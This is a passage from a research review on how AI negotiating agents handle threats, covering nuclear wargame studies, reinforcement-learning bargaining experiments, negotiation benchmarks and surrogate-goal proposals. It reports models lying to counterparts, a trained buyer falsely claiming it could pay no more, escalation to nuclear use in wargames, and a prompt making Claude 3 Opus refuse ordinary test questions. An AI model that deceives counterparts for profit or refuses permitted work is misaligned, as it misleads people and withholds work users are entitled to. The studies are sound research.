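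Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". They did so about as often after GPT-5.2's threats as after Claude's, even though GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through. Payne doesn't compare these rates with how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so the threats may have had a small effect or none, or may even have made de-escalation less likely.

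No model chose any of the eight options that gave something up. The mildest option they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules gave the models little reason to concede. Victory depended on territory, so giving in had a clear downside, while nuclear devastation mattered mainly because it weakened a country's forces. In the scenarios, backing down would also lose allies or encourage rivals. An agent that never conceded under these rules might still pay a supplier $10,000 to avoid a 30 per cent chance of losing $100,000.

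### What other wargames found

A few newer runs suggest that an agent's goal strongly affects whether it escalates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But they used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

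League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered, because their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They mention a rival explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, that models learn to escalate from training text full of deterrence theory. If the goal causes the escalation, a manufacturer that tells its agent to "win" a dispute may lead it to escalate needlessly when it would otherwise have settled.

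In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and more concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan. Nuclear use was usually limited when it occurred. Stalemates, pauses and bargaining were more common than clear victories.

Older studies also found that models escalated, but their results depended heavily on the set-up. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with the same model running all eight. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. The researchers warned that their prompts had probably affected the results.

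Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of that experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling it to think privately about de-escalation before each move lowered its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its answers less random lowered the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the calmer model may have judged its opponents better or may have yielded more easily to pressure. A similar instruction could lead a buying agent to pay every supplier that threatens it.

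*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 actions. The models couldn't reproduce the effects of individual players' backgrounds and preferences. This is a serious weakness if simulated opponents are meant to teach an agent to tell stubborn people from reasonable ones.

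### An AI opponent can be inconsistent without pretending

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single decisions rather than whole games. The roughly 380,000 answers covered escalation scenarios and three other areas of nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

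Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but the gap between his result and Jensen and colleagues' is much smaller than it seems, because his figure is per game and theirs is per decision. Even a 2 per cent chance per decision would lead to nuclear use in more than half of games with 40 decisions. Payne's models made about 650 moves. His appendix counts 28 moves at or above the level of a tactical strike, excluding the last turn of each game. Even if both sides had also made such a move in the last turn of every game, the total would be only 70, or 11 per cent of moves, which is still higher than Jensen and colleagues' figure.

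Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of escalation cases. In 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An AI supplier might likewise cancel one order and ship another after identical disputes, without madness, anger or pretence causing the difference.

The role also affected the answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect real strategy, but they suggest that Beta's description could have made any model playing it more reckless. Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English. Jensen and colleagues cite the paper's finding that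 some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

### One threatening agent in a group

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with stakes closer to commercial ones. Four agents shared a resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. They talked before each decision and had to avoid taking so much that the resource collapsed. The researchers scripted one of the four to behave badly in one of six ways, which included making threats, lying, taking too much and punishing others in ways that also hurt itself.

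When all four agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and cooperated, the resource lasted the full 12 rounds. With one disruptive agent, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average, and the average agent collected about 48 units instead of 120. With some weaker models, the resource could collapse even without a disruptive agent.

Threats did moderate damage compared with the other five behaviours. Greedy agents, and agents that rushed to take resources before others could, destroyed the resource fastest. Punishers did the least harm because they acted only when others broke the rules. Being willing to harm others, even at a loss to oneself, is therefore less destructive when they can avoid the harm by behaving well. But Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured the state of the resource and how much agents collected, not how often the others gave in to threats. The threatening agent also followed a script, so the experiment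 provides little evidence about whether the others could tell a real threat from an act.

### How much this says about commercial threats

Payne's players, like governments in real crises, lacked the courts, enforceable promises and alternative suppliers that a manufacturer can often use. The games were also close to zero-sum, since one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, whereas a supplier and a manufacturer both lose if an order fails. Because of these differences, and because Payne's three models have since been superseded, a manufacturer can't use the games to estimate how often a current agent would pay or refuse.

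Wargames may be more useful for finding weaknesses in an agent than for predicting what it will do. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames should today be used to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. A commercial version could give an agent the supplier's letter and vary the harm from cancellation, the supplier's record and its reputation for erratic behaviour. If the agent's answer changed with the reputation even when the chance of cancellation stayed the same, a supplier feigning irrationality could exploit the agent.

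## Could training make an agent too credulous or too ready to fight?

Wargames and bargaining experiments can show that an agent gives in too easily or fights too readily, but they seldom show why. One likely cause is training, especially if the developer used simulated negotiations in which counterparts carried out their threats more or less often than real ones do.

### How an agent learns the wrong odds

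In reinforcement learning, an agent negotiates many times in simulation, software scores each result, and training makes the replies that scored well more likely. Suppose the score is the manufacturer's gain or loss. As before, paying the supplier costs $10,000 and a cancellation costs $100,000, so the break-even probability is 10 per cent. Nobody tells the agent how often threats are real, and it ends up giving whichever answer scored better on average.

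If every supplier in training is bluffing, refusing never costs anything, and the agent learns to refuse every time. If it then negotiates in a market where 20 per cent of threats are real, refusing costs an average of $20,000 per threat, while paying would cost $10,000.

If 30 per cent of the threats in training are real, refusing costs $30,000 on average, so the agent learns to pay every time. Always paying is right only until pretenders discover the policy and start to threaten the agent too.

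An agent can do better if its training includes clues that separate real threats from bluffs, such as the storage bill. But it learns how reliable those clues are from simulated bluffers who, unlike real ones, don't try to fake them, so this skill may not last.

Training can also go wrong by chance, because the agent learns whether a threat was real only if it refuses. Suppose refusing is the right policy because only 5 per cent of threats are real. In the agent's first 20 refusals, there is about a 7.5 per cent chance that three or more end in cancellation, which would make threats look at least 15 per cent likely to be real. If the agent then switches to paying every time, it gets no further evidence to correct that estimate. A developer can prevent this by making the agent refuse some threats at random throughout training, when a cancellation hurts nobody.

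### What the training rewards

Many developers train models on people's approval instead of profit, by having human raters compare replies and making the kind they prefer more common. Suppose raters approve of 90 per cent of payments, 95 per cent of refusals after which the supplier ships, and only 5 per cent of refusals after which it cancels. An agent trained to win their approval will start paying when a threat is 5.6 per cent likely to be real, because raters dislike a cancellation much more than an unnecessary payment. If the raters admire toughness and approve of only 60 per cent of payments, the agent will refuse until the chance reaches 39 per cent. Neither threshold depends on what the manufacturer stands to lose.

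Approval-based training doesn't have to produce a soft negotiator. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, on bargaining dialogues that people preferred. The researchers trained the model only on deceptive set-ups but tested it in nine kinds of set-up, against a seller model it had not encountered before. They concluded that learning from human strategies gave more robust results than reasoning alone.

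A reward for closing deals pushes an agent towards paying. If training rewards only completed orders, regardless of price, any payment that lowers the risk of cancellation looks worthwhile. A milder version adds a bonus for each completed order to the manufacturer's gain or loss. If the bonus equals the harm from a cancellation, losing an order reduces the agent's reward by twice that harm, and its break-even probability falls from 10 to 5 per cent.

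*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found this kind of problem in practice. A model first trained on examples was fairly selective about which deals it accepted, but reinforcement learning made it less selective. The paper attributes this to a reward of zero for both sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss. It proposes either adding an explicit penalty for loss-making deals or training the model to avoid them before training it to seek more profit.

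Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can make the agent too ready to fight or too credulous. A copy in the supplier's role loses $30,000 whenever it cancels, so it should learn to ship after a refusal. The copy in the buyer's role then learns to refuse everything, and it never meets a committed type. But if early suppliers cancel at random half the time, the buyer may learn to pay before the suppliers learn to ship. Suppliers then no longer face refusals, so they never learn that cancelling is a mistake. Training can settle on a buyer that always pays and a supplier that might really cancel, although neither started with any reason to behave that way.

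### A buyer trained on profit

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained an AI buyer to maximise its bargaining profit. The buyer and seller both ran on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and haggled over 802 Amazon products for up to six rounds each. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller had a secret cost. The buyer scored 1 for buying at the seller's cost, 0 for paying its whole budget or making no deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget.

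Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 training steps, of 512 negotiations each, it learned to open much lower. Between steps 12 and 20 it pushed so hard for low prices that sellers consistently walked away, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers and the deal rate recovered. After step 30 it lowered its offers again, but by then it was better at persuading sellers to keep talking, and about 90 per cent of talks ended in a deal.

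The deadlock between steps 12 and 20 is a mild form of needless escalation. A developer who stopped training then would have had an agent that was too ready to hold out, and might not have noticed, because the average reward levelled off instead of falling. A few very good deals made up for the many failures. The share of talks that ended in a deal showed the problem much more clearly.

Rewarding the buyer for profit also trained it to act like a committed type. In one test, it had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne. The untrained model opened at $50, then announced $56 as its maximum and paid it. The trained model opened at $10 and eventually offered $30, saying "I can go no higher", although it could have paid $26 more. The seller accepted the $30 offer.

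Liu and colleagues then told sellers to beg, to insult and threaten, or to refuse almost every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, at its high reasoning setting. For GPT-5.4 against insulting and unyielding sellers, the paper reports higher scores in the appendix than in the main text, so the table shows both.

| Seller | Trained buyer's score | Its deal rate | GPT-5.4's score | Its deal rate |
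|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 92% | 0.40 | 92% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 77% | 0.38 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73% | 0.13 or 0.23 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 40% | 0.00 or 0.03 | 7% |

The trained buyer does better on either set of figures, though its lead against insulting sellers shrinks from about four times GPT-5.4's score to about twice. It also improves greatly on the untrained model, which broke its own budget in 37 per cent of talks with unyielding sellers, compared with about 1 per cent after training. The training included no sellers told to beg, insult or refuse, so the buyer's resistance to them did not come just from having faced such sellers before.

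These results are weak evidence of how the buyer would answer a real threat. Liu and colleagues' software stepped in whenever the seller tried to sell below its cost limit. No seller hurt itself to punish the buyer. An insulting seller could make threats, but the worst it could do was refuse to sell, which gave the buyer a score of zero. For an agent that will face real threats, this is close to training only against bluffers.

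Scoring a failed negotiation as zero may also make hard bargaining look safer than it is. Against GPT-5.4 as seller, the trained buyer scored 0.41 and closed 75 per cent of deals, while GPT-5.4 as buyer scored 0.18 and closed 91 per cent. If each failure had cost the buyer more than about one and a half times the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, GPT-5.4's softer bargaining would have been better. In the supplier's case, a cancellation costs ten times the amount in dispute.

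### Does profit make an agent more trusting?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tried to measure credulity directly. In each round, buyers and sellers simultaneously sent each other a price and a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. Another model, GPT-5.2, then read the negotiation and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against one's own interest. For credulity, 0 meant ignoring the other side's claims, 2 meant weighing them critically, and 4 meant trusting them fully even at a loss.

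They first tested five models without extra training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In some games, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only a range for its opponent's limit. The informed side often misled, with average honesty scores of 1.0 to 1.3. The uninformed side was slightly trusting, with average credulity scores of 2.3 to 2.7.

Yet the uninformed side got the better price, taking 58 to 70 per cent of the gain as buyer and 62 to 68 per cent as seller. It did not know its opponent's limit and opened with a demand beyond it about two thirds of the time, which fully informed players rarely did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to a commitment and cite Schelling's remark that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. An agent can therefore sound trusting and still bargain hard, much as some agents in other experiments recognised a tactic and paid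 anyway.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to increase its own profit. The ranges in the table cover two training methods. The price and honesty figures come from games in which only the trained side knew both limits, while the credulity figures come from games in which neither side knew both.

| Trained role | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the gain | Change in honesty | Change in credulity |
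|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | About 45% | About −0.35 | +0.11 to +0.12 |
| Seller | 35% to 47% | −0.44 to −0.72 | −0.40 to −0.65 |

Training on profit made both buyers and sellers less honest. It also made sellers more suspicious and buyers slightly more trusting, but when only the seller knew both limits, training left buyers' credulity unchanged or slightly lower.

The credulity scores are also a weak measure. When a second judge, GLM 5.2, scored the same negotiations, its credulity rankings correlated with GPT-5.2's at only 0.21 to 0.31, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for honesty. The scores don't track losses well either. One trained seller raised its average price slightly above the product's value to the buyer, so the buyer lost money, but the buyer's credulity score barely changed. Against the other trained seller, which charged less, the same untrained buyer's score rose by 0.46. A gullible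 agent's cost to its principal is easier to measure in dollars.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour instead of settling on an even split, and fewer talks ended in a deal. With one training method, when only the buyer knew both limits, the seller gained 15 per cent of the available surplus and the buyer lost 22 per cent. According to the main text, joint training reduced the total gain by up to 14 per cent. According to the appendix, that figure comes from games in which only the seller used the trained model, and the largest loss when both sides used it was 8 per cent.

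In one comparison, removing the written messages almost eliminated the separately trained buyer's price advantage, so that advantage had depended on persuasion. A separately trained seller kept its high prices without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63 to 2.5 per cent. It had learned to make aggressive demands that buyers rarely accepted without an explanation.

The training software ran each scenario 16 times and replaced the rewards with their ranks from worst to best, so that a few extreme results couldn't dominate. This would matter a great deal if the model had to answer threats like the supplier's, because the agent needs to learn about the extreme result. A refusal that ends in shipment ranks above a payment, and a refusal that ends in cancellation ranks below it, whether the cancellation costs $11,000 or $1 million. An agent trained on ranks would therefore learn which answer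 does better more often, not which costs less on average. It would keep refusing until half of all threats were real, although the break-even probability is 10 per cent.

Liu and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and 1, which could have a similar effect. If training counted no loss as larger than $30,000, the agent would refuse unless a threat was at least 33 per cent likely to be real. Both techniques make training more stable, and neither does much harm when only a price is at stake. But using them to teach an agent about rare, severe harm would make it too ready to fight.

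### Does human feedback raise the threshold for a fight?

In Payne's nuclear wargames, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game when there was no deadline, but it escalated sharply and won most of its games when there was one. He suggests the restraint comes from training on human feedback. Raters reward helpful and harmless replies, so a model might come to value de-escalation for its own sake, even when that makes it lose. Because deadlines overcame the restraint, he thinks the training sets a high threshold for escalation rather than ruling it out.

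Some of GPT-5.2's reasoning fits this. It described one objective as recovering territory while avoiding a spiral into nuclear use, whereas Claude often accepted a high risk of escalation to win. Even when GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes, it said it would limit them to military targets and avoid cities. Models also behaved differently in the same scenario, a crisis over an alliance. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack in a game that lasted 16 turns.

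Payne acknowledges that he can't prove the hypothesis because he has no access to OpenAI's training details. The models may also differ because the companies built them on different base models, the versions before any training on feedback. He also cites an earlier tournament of simple cooperation games, in which previous OpenAI models were highly cooperative even when hostile opponents exploited them. This suggests that the difference between the companies' models is lasting, but it doesn't identify the cause.

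Anthropic and Google also use human feedback, yet their models escalated readily, so feedback in general can't explain the difference, though OpenAI's particular raters or instructions might. Training may not be needed to explain the effect of deadlines either, since a losing player with one turn left has little to gain from restraint, and the scenarios also differed. A much better test would put the same base model through the same crises before and after training on human feedback.

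If the hypothesis is right, a buying agent could make both errors in turn. Suppliers would learn that the agent gives way in ordinary disputes and would press it harder. Then, with a production deadline approaching, the agent might refuse a demand worth accepting or cancel the whole contract. A principal that had tested it only in relaxed negotiations would see the first error but not expect the second.

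Payne offers two explanations for why no model ever made a concession. Training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of his games gave players little reason to concede, so we can't tell from the games which explanation is right.

### How to test for each error

How often an agent gives in overall is a poor measure of its judgement. Suppose two agents face the same threats, half of them 2 per cent likely to be real and half 30 per cent likely. The first agent gives in to 40 per cent of each kind. The second never gives in to the weak threats and gives in to 80 per cent of the strong ones. Both give in 40 per cent of the time overall, but the first wastes an average of $7,600 per threat and the second $2,000.

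A tester should therefore control how often threats come true. A scripted supplier could carry out its threats after a fixed percentage of the agent's refusals, and the agent could see an accurate record of what happened after, say, 50 earlier refusals. The tester would repeat this at rates from zero to 50 per cent and plot how often the agent gives in. With 100 runs at each rate, if the agent gives in about half the time, chance could shift the measured percentage by about 10 points in either direction.

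For the supplier's threat, a good agent's curve stays near zero below 10 per cent and rises steeply above it. If the curve rises at 3 per cent, the agent is too credulous, and if it rises at 30 per cent, it is too ready to fight. A flat curve means the agent ignores the odds, perhaps because it learned a single answer in training. The tester should then double the harm from cancellation, which halves the break-even probability. If the curve doesn't move left, the agent has probably memorised a threshold and isn't weighing the harm.

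The supplier's tone should vary independently of the true rate. An agent that pays furious suppliers more often than calm ones with the same record is responding to tone. Pointless threats provide a further control, because a good agent never pays to prevent them. Models sometimes give in to them as readily as to real threats. If an agent pays to prevent 30 per cent of pointless threats, some of its payments in the main test are probably also a response to the form of the threat.

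The tester should vary deadlines in the same way, running each scenario with no deadline, a distant one and an immediate one, and changing nothing else. A deadline may justify a different answer if it leaves the manufacturer no time to find other parts, but the tester can also keep the manufacturer's options for finding them the same. Any remaining change in the agent's answers would point to the kind of hidden threshold Payne suspects.

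Scripted suppliers will miss weaknesses that their designer didn't think of. To find these, the tester can train an opponent that is rewarded for every dollar it gets from the agent. The difference between what this opponent earns and what an ordinary supplier earns is a measure of how far the agent's credulity can be exploited. The tester should train opponents from several different models, because one that succeeds only by using a particular phrase is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against other attackers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* similarly recommends training the agent itself against a population of opponents or its own earlier versions instead of one fixed counterpart.

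Such an opponent would not reveal that an agent fights too readily, because it would soon stop threatening an agent that always refuses, and that agent would look perfect. The tester also needs committed suppliers that keep making threats and carry them out, so that the test also measures the losses from unwise refusals.

### What existing benchmarks cover

The threat scenarios by Oesterheld and colleagues come closest to testing how an agent answers threats. They include pointless threats, and each scenario has labels for features that should affect the answer, such as whether there is a reason to believe the threat (for example, the threatener is "known for being vindictive"), whether giving in would influence later dealings, and whether it is unknown what the threatener stands to lose. A tester could check whether an agent gives in more often when a threat is credible and less often when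 others will learn of its answer. The researchers also trained a model only on threats of immoral acts, such as violence or spreading lies, and tested it on the other threats to see whether what it learned carried over. But the labels describe credibility in words and don't specify how often threateners carry out their threats.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark built around a simulated counterpart. The evaluator knows the counterpart's exact price limit, urgency and attitude, which ranges from conciliatory to aggressive. The simulator chooses each price or refusal first, and a language model then writes the message to go with it, so the words can express pressure without changing what the counterpart does. Some negotiations vary the counterpart's urgency, and in others no acceptable deal exists.

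Thirteen models each took part in 1,800 negotiations, and nearly all of them almost never agreed to an impossible deal. But every model earned less when the counterpart's messages contained real clues about its attitude, by about 1 to 6 per cent of the available gain. Most models did worst against the adversarial counterpart, which bargained hard and used pressuring language.

Zhang and colleagues also gave agents the exact probability of each possible type. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's play and the best possible play, and 18 per cent of the gap for Grok 4.20. Many agents evidently need practice in acting on the odds as well as in estimating them, as Cosentino and colleagues found with car sellers. A test could separate these two weaknesses by giving an agent the true rate at which threats are carried out.

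Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used cases from business-school negotiation courses. They excluded models that didn't reliably walk away when no deal could suit both sides, and had the rest negotiate against one another, so each one faced many styles of bargaining. They also measured how often models lied, and found that Gemini 3 Pro did so about 40 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 34 per cent. These are useful checks on an agent's discipline and honesty, but talks last at most six rounds, so the benchmark doesn't compare different deadlines. When talks fail, each side gets its best alternative rather than a loss inflicted by the other side.

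TERMS-Bench would be the easiest of these to adapt, because the evaluator already controls everything the counterpart does. Its counterpart can walk away only from an offer that breaks the counterpart's price limit, and the agent loses nothing if the negotiation fails. A tester would need to add a demand backed by a threat, a fixed probability that the counterpart carries out the threat if the agent refuses, and a loss for both sides when it does.

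## How can the damage be limited when the agent judges wrongly?

An agent that can't reliably tell counterparts who are truly committed to their threats from those who are pretending will sometimes refuse a threat that turns out to be real. Better forecasts make this mistake rarer, but a principal can also reduce the harm each one does by trying to change what counterparts threaten to do, or by taking ordinary business precautions such as having a second supplier.

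### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent in the hope that counterparts will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first wrote about it publicly in 2017.

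In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her values so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now get money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice is as likely to pay as before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she survives.

The manufacturer could do something similar with money:

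1. Before any dispute, it tells its agent to treat a supplier's threat to burn its own money like a threat to cancel that would cost the supplier the same amount.
2. It shows suppliers this instruction.
3. A supplier writes that it will burn $30,000 unless it gets an extra $10,000.
4. The agent estimates the chance that the supplier will do it, and pays if that chance is above 10 per cent, as if $100,000 were at stake.
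5. If the agent refuses and the supplier burns the money, the supplier still ships the parts.

| | Manufacturer, if the threat is to cancel | Manufacturer, if the threat is to burn money | Supplier, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| The agent refuses and the supplier backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent refuses and the supplier carries out the threat | −$100,000 | 0 | −$30,000 |

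The supplier's results are the same whichever threat it makes, and the manufacturer's are the same or better. The surrogate goal is therefore an example of a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers people who send representatives to play a game for them and can tell the representatives to ignore some strategies or to value the results differently. Such instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave nobody worse off, however the representatives would have played. The two firms therefore don't have to agree on what is fair or on how often the agent would give in.

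In the single-threat game with 20 committed suppliers in 1,000, the manufacturer lost an average of $2,000 per supplier, about two thirds of it from cancellations. If every supplier switched to burning money, the loss would fall to about $670. This remaining loss is payments, which a surrogate goal does not reduce, as Baumann acknowledges, so a pretender gets exactly as much as before.

Not every committed supplier would switch from cancelling to burning money. A stubborn firm that carries out its threats to protect its reputation could do either just as easily. But the angry sales director wants to hurt the manufacturer, and burning his own firm's money wouldn't do that. A supplier bound by the $40,000 forfeit would still cancel too, because that remains its cheapest option. Surrogate goals are therefore weakest against some of the counterparties a pretender is most likely to imitate.

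Other safe Pareto improvements require both sides to take part. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes how players can settle a dispute through a "token game", in which they choose symbolic moves after promising to turn the result into real actions and payments. One example is based on Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The token game halves every payoff and adds 2.5, so each player gets −2 instead of −9 when both dare, and no other result gets worse. Because the relative differences between the payoffs stay the same, the players have no reason to play the token game differently from the original.

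The players produce the −2 by holding a lottery that still has a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash; otherwise, both swerve. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, safe Pareto improvements were considerably more common and more valuable when players could pay each other.

### Can a language model adopt a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the goal of preventing people from burning money. Each of their 101 scenarios contains an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on adverts attacking the user's business, and a surrogate threat to burn the same amount. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and the researchers selected and corrected them. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers tested models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

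They compared three main methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the matching ordinary ones. It used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three separate steps** split the task between prompts. One asked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, another translated it into the matching ordinary threat, and the last asked for a decision on the translated version.

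A fourth method was the three-step procedure with a fine-tuned translator. The steps are separate because a model that can identify a surrogate threat might refuse to give in, since the threat wouldn't hurt its user. In the last step, the model receives only what looks like an ordinary threat.

The researchers measured success by how closely a model's answers to surrogate threats matched its original answers to ordinary ones. For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers of each kind and squared the difference between the two rates of giving in. A model that gave in to 40 per cent of ordinary threats and 50 per cent of surrogate threats would score 0.01, and a perfect match would score zero. They also corrected for chance, because otherwise a model that truly gave in half the time in both cases would score 0.025 on average, as if the rates differed by 16 percentage points.

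They also checked 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with this goal shouldn't, for example, spend its user's money campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
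| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

The simple prompt also changed how models answered ordinary threats and made Claude 3 Opus much worse at general test questions, apparently because it refused more of them. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on either. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, although GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that they had results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

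The experiment shows that an agent can treat a threat to burn money like a threat to do harm, but no threatener in it had to choose between the two, so it doesn't show whether anyone would make the harmless threat. The models could also only give in or refuse, while real targets have other options, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. For example, an agent might respond to a supplier's threat to cancel by ordering replacement parts. If it treated a threat to burn money as a threat to cancel, it might order those parts needlessly.

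### Will counterparts threaten the surrogate goal?

A supplier that doesn't believe in the surrogate goal will threaten to cancel. Baumann notes that this leaves the target no worse off than before, as long as it still responds to ordinary threats in the same way. But in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he explains that it is hard to make a surrogate goal credible, because people judge what an agent cares about by its behaviour, and a good surrogate goal should not affect behaviour until someone makes a threat. He suggests building AI systems whose goals others can inspect.

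The manufacturer's managers may be harder to trust than its agent, because they have to let the agent pay $10,000 to stop a supplier from burning its own money, and any sensible manager would want to veto that. If suppliers expect a veto, they will go back to threatening to cancel. One possible remedy is a commitment that others can check afterward. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such commitments as a basis for safe Pareto improvements. An auditor could publish how the agent responded to past threats of each kind.

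Suppliers may also ignore the surrogate goal because they know their own costs better than the manufacturer does. Suppose cancelling would cost suppliers between $15,000 and $45,000, spread evenly. If the agent treats burning $30,000 as equal to cancelling, half of them will find it cheaper to threaten cancellation. If it accepted a threat to burn only $15,000, nearly all of them would threaten that instead, but threats would be cheaper to carry out, so more suppliers would make them. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem, in which a more attractive surrogate goal deflects more threats but weakens the target's bargaining position.

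Even a well-priced surrogate goal could attract new threats, because breaking a contract may lead to a lawsuit and burning money usually doesn't. If a supplier that cancels can expect to pay $20,000 in damages on top of its $30,000 loss, the equivalent threat is to burn $50,000. Baumann recommends keeping threats exactly as attractive as they were. He warns that making them less attractive, as a policy of blanket refusal does, gives threateners a reason to punish the target by attacking what it really values.

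Widespread use would also let one person exploit many agents at once. If 1,000 manufacturers' agents all try to prevent money from being burned, one person could threaten them all with burning the same $30,000 and ask each for $10,000. That person might have no contract with any of them and no other way to hurt them. Each agent should therefore respond only to a counterpart that could have made a matching real threat, and should count only the money that the counterpart would burn because that agent refused. An agent using the three-step method would need to check this before translating, or it might invent a real threat.

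### Would both sides accept the arrangement?

Once refusing a threat does no harm, the manufacturer will be strongly tempted to refuse every threat. Suppliers that foresee this will go back to threatening to cancel. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects counterparts to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't lead the other side to bargain harder, and he describes two ways they might check this.

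"Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the counterpart had stayed out. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. Suppose an agent asks for 60 per cent of a gain whether or not the supplier joins, but chose that figure because it expected the supplier to join. If it had expected the supplier to stay out, it would have asked for 50. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition counterparts would insist on. If they insist on foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition, a principal may need to adopt the surrogate goal before settling any other bargaining policy, so that the agent already cares about surrogate threats when it sets its demands.

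In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when each side would choose such an arrangement for itself. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their owners. Each owner has a favourite slot, worth 3 to that owner and 1 to the other. A third slot is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting, which is worth 0 to both.

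Each owner can add a renegotiation clause to the assistant's program. The assistant makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and the other program has a matching clause, both switch to the third slot. If the other program has no such clause, nothing changes. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding some clause of this kind never lowers a player's expected payoff, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. With a more flexible clause and further assumptions, each player gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 1 here.

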